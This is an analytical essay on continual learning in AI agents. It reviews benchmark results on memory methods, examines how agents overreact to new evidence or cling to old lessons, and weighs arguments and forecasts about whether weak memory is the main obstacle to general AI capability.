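The error ranges probably understate the true uncertainty because they reflect only the runs with experience. The researchers ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it. GPT-5.4's poker winnings without experience ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across the four memory setups, although nothing carried over from one hand to the next. Differences in the instructions might explain some of that variation, but a good deal of it is probably luck.

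The domain results suggest that each approach suits different work. Mem0 did better on database questions and programming, where an agent can often use a single fact, such as the name of a table. Plain context did better at radio monitoring, where the agent must report every known channel after each scan. By the end there are 13 channels, but Mem0 supplied only ten memories at a time. A memory can describe more than one channel, but searching for a few relevant facts is still a poor way to recover all of them.

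The length of the tasks also favours plain context. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) acknowledges that they may be too short to expose the limits of plain context.

Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, so their results don't show how fine-tuning or test-time training would compare. In a Snorkel AI podcast, Asawa predicts that learning in the weights will eventually allow better performance and be more stable than managing context, but nobody has yet published a result for such a method on this benchmark.

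### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Two systems with the same gain may learn in different ways. One might carry its knowledge into a changed situation, while the other learns quickly after each change but has to begin again at the next one. To tell them apart, Asawa and colleagues divide each series at the points where the conditions change, such as the database migration. They attribute the gain on the first task after a change to stability, because the agent can use only what it learned earlier. They attribute the gain on the remaining tasks to plasticity. With each part weighted by its share of the tasks,

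normalized gain = stability + plasticity

The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning. Claude Code and systems that kept the full history adapted better within each set of conditions. ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The stability figures rest on very few tasks. In the database series, only questions 1 and 21 count, and the agent has no experience when it answers question 1. The measure also differs from the usual meaning of stability, which is keeping the ability to do earlier tasks. An agent could do badly on question 21 and still remember the old database perfectly. The poker series comes closer to the usual meaning because two kinds of opponent return after the agent has played someone else.

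### A head start on research problems

Agents may gain more from experience when they have more time to work on each problem. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of three to five machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The problems included forecasting electricity use, predicting whether a loan would be repaid and finding the formula behind a set of data. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time. Excluding the first problem in each series left 32 comparisons per agent.

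They scored the final solution and also how quickly the agent found good ones. The speed score is the average, over the whole time allowed, of the best result so far. Suppose two agents both reach a quality of 80 out of 100 and never improve on it. If one gets there after 6 minutes and the other after 15, their speed scores are

80 × 24/30 = 64 and 80 × 15/30 = 40

| Agent | Gain in speed score | Gain in final quality | Minutes to first working solution, with and without experience |
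|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 | 9.5 and 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 | 7.7 and 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 | 6.1 and 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 | 8.4 and 9.2 |

Experience helped every agent to start faster, but only Sonnet's final solutions were much better. On average, the experienced agents' best solutions were 24 points ahead of those from agents without experience after a quarter of the time, but only 1.2 points ahead at the end. A faster start is still useful when computing time is expensive.

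Sonnet's advantage in final quality was also uneven. Sonnet gained 41.2 points at finding formulas and 18.5 at energy forecasting, but an average of 1.2 across the other seven kinds of problem. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparisons only for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lucky or unlucky run could have affected any of the other agents' figures.

A further experiment tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Agents started each energy forecasting problem in a new session. Some received cards summarising lessons from earlier problems in the same series, some received cards from unrelated forecasting problems, and others received none. Compared with no cards, relevant cards improved Sonnet's final result by 14.7 points and unrelated cards improved it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.8 points.

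The unrelated cards may have helped because they contained good general advice about forecasting, but with only four problems per agent, chance could also be responsible. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points for three of the four agents tested, although those agents' speed scores fell. Sonnet's first solution got 2.9 points worse, but its speed score rose by 25.6. Relevant cards did not consistently improve the final results. Comparing notes only with no memory at all can therefore make them look useful even when notes about something else would have worked as well.

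Qin and colleagues cite another benchmark, AgentCL (Yiheng Shu and others, June 2026), to support the warning that keeping experience doesn't always help. AgentCL uses controlled series of tasks in coding, deep research and language reasoning to test memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned from different tasks.

### Results for newer models

Most of the models in the original Continual Learning Bench results are now several releases old. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems. According to the company's podcast page, when Anthropic released Fable, it used the benchmark to show that the model outperformed systems built on Opus or Sonnet. The leaderboard has no Fable entry, so we can't compare its gain with theirs.

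Anthropic reported a related result in its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5. When the model played Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, access to a persistent notes file improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This result measures a kind of gain, because it compares each model with and without its notes. But we can't tell from the ratio how large either improvement was, and one game is a narrow test.

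*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is a larger benchmark of people and AI agents working together, with simulated software and office materials. It also identifies continual learning as a major challenge for current agent software. An agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so how far it gets depends on both its initial ability and what it learns. Comparing the agent with one that resets between levels would help separate these two effects.

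### Storage and judgement

An agent may fail to improve because it lost the information it needed, or because it had the information but used it badly. Most published examples show the second problem.

In the sales task, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had predicted too many sales of king-size bed frames in New York. Its next forecast kept sales flat at about 228 a year through 2039. The score fell to 0.936, so the agent decided it had predicted too few and raised its figure for 2039 to 499. Each score covers 75 forecasts, so a drop of less than 0.01 is very weak evidence about one product in one city. A sensible agent would have tried a value between the two earlier forecasts.

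An agent in the disease task made the opposite error. It had a notepad and had already worked through three kinds of study when it reached study 15. The new study lacked the variables the agent needed for 28 of the 36 groups of patients, so it had to use evidence from the earlier studies. Instead, it dismissed that evidence as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here" and gave all 28 groups the same survival estimates. Its reward was 0.005, against an average maximum of 0.162. Asawa points out that the agent's problem was failing to recognise that the evidence applied, not simply having nowhere to store it.

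Agents can also trust old lessons too much. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early, incorrect beliefs about the database after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggests, only as an intuition, that writing a belief in a file may make this worse, because a model may be confident in its notes and find them harder to revise. One of Qin and colleagues' examples fits this. Sonnet had a working solution in 9 minutes after reading cards that recommended a particular kind of forecasting model. With unrelated cards it took 21 minutes, but it tried more approaches and ended with a smaller error, 0.543 instead of 0.588.

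A correct lesson can do harm when an agent applies it too widely. Opus 5 once spent all its time on a large experiment and submitted nothing. It then wrote a rule for itself to produce a valid solution within about three minutes before trying to improve it. On a later problem, it followed the rule by training a simple model on part of the data, made only two valid attempts, and scored 0.978. A copy without that experience made eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were running on the same computer, which may have contributed to the difference in speed, but the rule clearly changed how the agent worked.

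Overreacting to the latest result and clinging to an old belief are both errors in how much weight to give new evidence. In a simple model, an agent that believes a value is b and then observes e changes its belief to

b′ = b + k(e − b)

The agent keeps only the latest observation if k is 1 and ignores new evidence if k is 0. The right value depends on how noisy the evidence is and whether the world has changed. When the agent infers furniture sales from one overall score, k should be small. After the database migration, k should be close to 1 for the location of current electronics prices and close to 0 for facts that nobody altered. A memory system with a fixed k can't be right for both, so the agent has to judge each case.

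Better storage can't supply that judgement. The systems that kept their full history usually had all their earlier work available, but even the best of them achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall arises because the maximum is unattainable, and some may come from the difficulty of combining facts across a long context. Storage would matter more over months of work, when the history no longer fits in the context window. Retrieval can also fail simply because a model doesn't check its memory. In one case in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude risked disrupting a meeting this way, although its memory contained a solution.

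Changing the weights wouldn't necessarily help either. An agent that trained itself on the mistaken conclusion that bed-frame sales would stay flat would only make the error more permanent. Qin and colleagues recommend recording the conditions under which each lesson applies and testing it again before relying on it. Before release, a developer can also train a model to manage its notes better, which is how Asawa describes Anthropic's approach with Fable. The weights would still be frozen during use, but the model would be better at deciding what to learn.

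## Whether weak memory is the main obstacle to general capability

Patel argued in June 2025 that weak memory was the bottleneck to general capability, and Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar claim that October. AI has changed enough since then to test these claims. If AI agents often misjudge evidence they already have, better memory might help them less than its advocates expect.

### What the claim predicts

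If weak memory is the main obstacle, models should keep getting better at problems that include all the information needed to solve them, but make little progress at work that people learn through months of experience. Their performance at that work should jump once their memory improves.

A simple model shows why the jump matters most. Suppose the weakest of three abilities, each scored out of 100, limits performance at a job: reasoning (a), memory (s) and one other (b).

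performance = min(a, s, b)

Suppose a model's performance equals the score of its weakest ability, and it scores 80 in reasoning, 20 in memory and 70 in a third ability. Its performance is then 20. Raising reasoning to 95 changes nothing, while raising memory to 90 lifts performance to 70. If the third ability were only 30, the same improvement in memory would lift performance only to 30. Memory is the weakest ability in both cases, so we can't tell from a poor result today whether it is the main obstacle or just the first of several.

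### Gains on self-contained problems

Models have quickly become much better at solving self-contained problems. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) traces this progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

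Models also improved quickly at software tasks. Forecasters often track a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of this figure that already seemed clearly too low by early March. By the end of the year, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

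In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to learn the rules of each environment for itself. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve every environment. In November, according to the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

These results fit the bottleneck claim, but most rival explanations also predict them.

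### Why these results don't settle the matter for jobs

A model working on a proof can try again as often as it likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. A proof checker can then pick out an attempt that worked. The model doesn't need to remember one problem when it starts the next for this to work. A lawyer's assistant with the same 1% chance gets only one attempt at a trial, and may not find out for months which decision lost it.

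Patel made a related point in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that models had improved slowly at operating a computer, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through, because a task must also be "grindable". This means that many copies of a model can practise it in identical simulations. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites for this purpose, but it is hard to simulate an election, or a business that takes years to succeed or fail.

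The tasks models succeeded at in 2026 differ in two other ways from a job that someone learns over months. An ARC-AGI-3 environment is short enough for the system to carry forward a record of what has happened, whereas an employee has to use in June what a client said in January. In programming, the code preserves much of what earlier workers learned. Good results on either kind of task show that a model can reason and adapt when it has the relevant record, but not how it performs when nobody has written one.

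### Evidence from work that takes months to learn

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows an AI system through several months in one job and compares it with a newly hired person, so the available evidence is indirect.

One example comes from Patel's own workplace. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he told listeners in November 2026 that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He was answering a reader who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel replied that the models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their lack of basic learning ability did reduce their productivity. His argument predicts this pattern, but he reported no new trial of a model with a well-organised record of past edits.

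The prediction of little progress is too strong for at least one demanding occupation, AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. New researchers normally need time to learn how a laboratory works, yet models with frozen weights took on a large share of the work. But much of this work leaves a record in code and experimental results, and Anthropic also released new models during those months, so the rising share doesn't mean that any one model learned its job.

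Developers' spending provides another clue. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for special practice environments to teach models skills such as building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, and that general intelligence was not close if they weren't. Almost a year later, the trade was still growing. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts it at $10 billion and describes environments for tasks as narrow as buying a foreign company with borrowed money.

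Companies might still buy such environments if models could learn at work, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for web browsers and other standard tools but doubts that it works for skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him that she had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objected that nobody would build a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, whereas a person simply learns them.

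That is a good description of why people are useful, and the continued spending suggests that models haven't caught up. But neither shows that weak memory is the cause, because a model might store every correction the biologist made and still fail to recognise the next macrophage.

### How Patel changed his mind

In December 2025, even Patel, one of the best-known advocates of the memory argument, expected memory to be one obstacle in a series. He thought AI companies would make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but that matching people at it could take another 5 to 10 years. He also predicted that he would then find something else missing. Models had already acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples and the ability to reason, each of which he had once thought might be enough.

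By June 2026, Patel had tied weak memory to a second weakness, inefficient learning. He estimates in Dwarkesh Podcast that models in training learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do. Models learn far more efficiently from material in their context window, but the accumulated context becomes too large to keep. Changing the weights would make the learning last but lose that efficiency. Cursor's autocomplete model can keep learning because it practises one prediction task on more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any single employee generates. On this account, a system needs to learn from a few experiences and retain what it learns.

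That summer, Patel debated AI risk with Ryan Greenblatt on his podcast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, a blog commentary, expresses relief that Patel never used the phrase "continual learning" in the episode. He argued instead that models master a skill only when developers have checkable examples of it. The commentary objects that today's models weren't trained on examples of everything they can do, so skills must carry over from simpler examples.

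The phrase appeared again in August in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Patel still doubted that AI could do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on files written between sessions. Most of the essay is about what would change once models could learn at work. He predicted that customers would find it harder to switch provider, because it would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. The company with the best model would also pull further ahead, since more users would give it more to learn from. In December he had expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, and had not expected the first company to make one to gain a runaway advantage.

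His forecast for AI as a whole changed in November. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He then expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel cites progress in mathematics as a major reason. He argues that current systems are very persistent and good at connecting ideas from different fields, and that AI research rewards both. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics. But he argues that mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method works, which they can test by experiment. In his view, even the transformer combined existing ideas, and someone could have invented it about two years earlier.

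This reverses a view he held a year before. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to make machines learn like people. He now thinks a system can be narrowly good at AI research and still produce a much more general successor. He expects such research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He still says current models can't learn a job, but he no longer thinks this will delay general capability for long.

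He also points to signs that the speed-up has begun. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to its estimate of AI's share, and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version. The speed-up is probably real, but outsiders can't check how large it is.

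Patel's June essay gives a reason to doubt that automated research will solve memory as fast as other problems. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text in one experiment. Testing whether it learns a job over six months takes either six months or a realistic simulation of the job, and Patel argued that many jobs are too hard to simulate. In the November discussion, a critic, Cindy Wu, similarly objects that choosing a measure models can't game is most of the work. Patel replies that general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. That would test fast learning well, but a system could get a perfect score and remember nothing about the game a month later.

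### Forecasts that continual learning would arrive in 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast. He predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. As of early December, no released model is known to learn from each user's work by changing its weights, though unreleased models might do better. In August, Patel was still writing about working continual learning as a future development. Agents' uneven gains from experience fall well short of the solution Douglas forecast, although his forecast could be called partly right if notes files and long context windows count, since both improved during the year.

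Others argued that the main ideas were already available. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* bases its case on Hope and on Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory module whose weights change when the model receives surprising input. After fine-tuning, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens. The post predicts that leading models will soon use such techniques, and notes that Google's Jeff Dean has said future Gemini models could use Titans.

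The post acknowledges that the experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Hope, said it might be enough for continual learning, "but I doubt that". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes a model forget a little less. People still have to prepare its training data, whereas an employee decides what is worth learning from an ordinary day.

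Cost could also limit the use of these methods once they work, because providers save money by serving many users with the same weights, and personal weights would lose that saving. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a provider needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to serve DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, efficiently. One person with personal weights might need over a hundred times as much computation per answer, while a large company could share one set among its staff. So the overhang argument is reasonable for ideas but weaker for products, and businesses would probably get such models before individuals.

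| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas: a satisfying solution in 2026 | No released model has one |
| Patel, December 2025: an AI company releases something in 2026 that it calls continual learning | The closest releases rewrite notes and leave the weights alone |
| *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*: methods like Titans and Hope reach leading models fairly soon | No leading developer has announced one |
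| Patel, June 2026: by the end of 2027, a model may work with someone for a week and then learn from it | Still open |
| Khoja: even odds of a score above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test by the end of 2028 | Still open |

Because these methods haven't reached users, nobody has been able to test whether performance jumps when storage improves. The closest comparison is ChatGPT's memory feature, which became roughly twice as accurate at recalling facts between 2024 and 2026. ChatGPT does not seem to have suddenly improved at doing whole jobs after that. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the feature mostly stores facts about users and Patel's argument was about skills.

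*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes giving a model the information it needs from making it more intelligent. Better notes can provide the information, but the post argues that greater intelligence has to wait for the next generation of models.

### Other candidates for the main obstacle

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the most basic problem is generalization, or how well a model applies what it has learned to new cases. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to StationLM, which publishes podcast summaries, the interview contrasted models' excellent benchmark results with their much poorer real-world performance. If Sutskever is right, perfect storage alone would do little for a model.

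But Sutskever also regards continual learning as a bottleneck, so he doesn't really oppose the memory argument. Weak memory and poor generalization are hard to separate in practice, because someone who generalizes well needs fewer examples and so has less to store. Patel's account of learning efficiently from a few experiences combines memory and generalization.

Another candidate is the difference between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in November 2026, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. This explains the events of 2026 at least as well as memory does. Mathematics is both self-contained and checkable, while editing a podcast is neither, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. It would be more useful to test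 tasks that have only one of these features, such as writing a good short story, which needs no memory of earlier work but is hard to check, or keeping one company's accounts for a year, which needs a lot of memory but produces work that is in large part easy to check.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capability. In December 2025, Patel dismissed that kind of explanation as "cope". He argued that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly and that a truly capable AI would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. His argument works well for jobs that already have a clear place for a new worker, but less well where a firm must first decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes or what it may see, and a better memory would make some of those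 decisions harder.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), neither Ege Erdil nor Daniel Kokotajlo treats memory as the factor that decides when full automation arrives. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 because he doubts that AI can improve itself very far on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He puts the chance of such a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. He accepts that current models learn inefficiently from data but expects this to "melt away" once AI does the research.

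Metacast's earlier interview with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, uses the Industrial Revolution as an example. More horsepower was part of it, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues use horsepower to argue that one weak component limits an engine, but the historical comparison suggests that even a perfect engine would not transform an economy by itself.

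Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a middle position. He agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years and that this will make research easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, automated research could speed up other progress but not the change that, according to the memory argument, general capability requires.

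Hendrycks and colleagues' results also suggest that there are several obstacles, since GPT-5 missed far more points on other abilities than on memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, compared with 88.9% for people, and that the best models were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. They expected ordinary engineering to close these gaps, so memory could be the last obstacle left even if it does not cause most current failures.

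### What would separate a main obstacle from one of several

An employer could learn a lot by giving the same job to an AI system and a new employee, with the same written records, and measuring both on the first day and again after six months. If H is the person's performance and M the system's, the final gap is

H₆ − M₆ = (H₀ − M₀) + [(H₆ − H₀) − (M₆ − M₀)]

The first term on the right is the gap before either the person or the system has any experience of the job, and the second is the difference in how much they improve. Suppose the person goes from 50 to 80. A system that goes from 60 to 65 ends 15 points behind despite starting 10 points ahead, so its smaller improvement explains the whole gap. A system that goes from 30 to 55 ends 25 points behind, but 20 of those points were there on the first day, and better memory would do little to reduce them.

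The employer would also have to check whether the system's notes contained the lesson it needed, because a system can have a lesson and still misapply it. Testing skills that nobody can write down requires a different comparison, between two copies of the same model that differ only in whether their weights continue to be updated.

| Observation | Memory is the main obstacle | Memory is one of several |
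|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without learning in its weights, across many jobs | Large gains in most of them | Large gains in a few, and then another weakness shows |
| A newcomer and a model on the first day, with the same records | About equal, or the model is ahead | The person is already well ahead |
| Tasks that need no memory but are hard to check | Models do nearly as well as on checkable ones | Models do much worse |
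| Firms that get a model able to learn their work | They soon give it whole jobs | They still adopt it slowly |
| AI research by models with frozen weights | They fail to replace experienced researchers | They automate most of it |

The last of these may be answered first, since Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Success would show that memory was not the main obstacle in that occupation, but not whether it is in jobs where the work is harder to check. Erdil offers an easier test. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store. Some of those games take a person dozens of hours, far longer than an ARC-AGI-3 environment, and require the player to keep using information from near the beginning.
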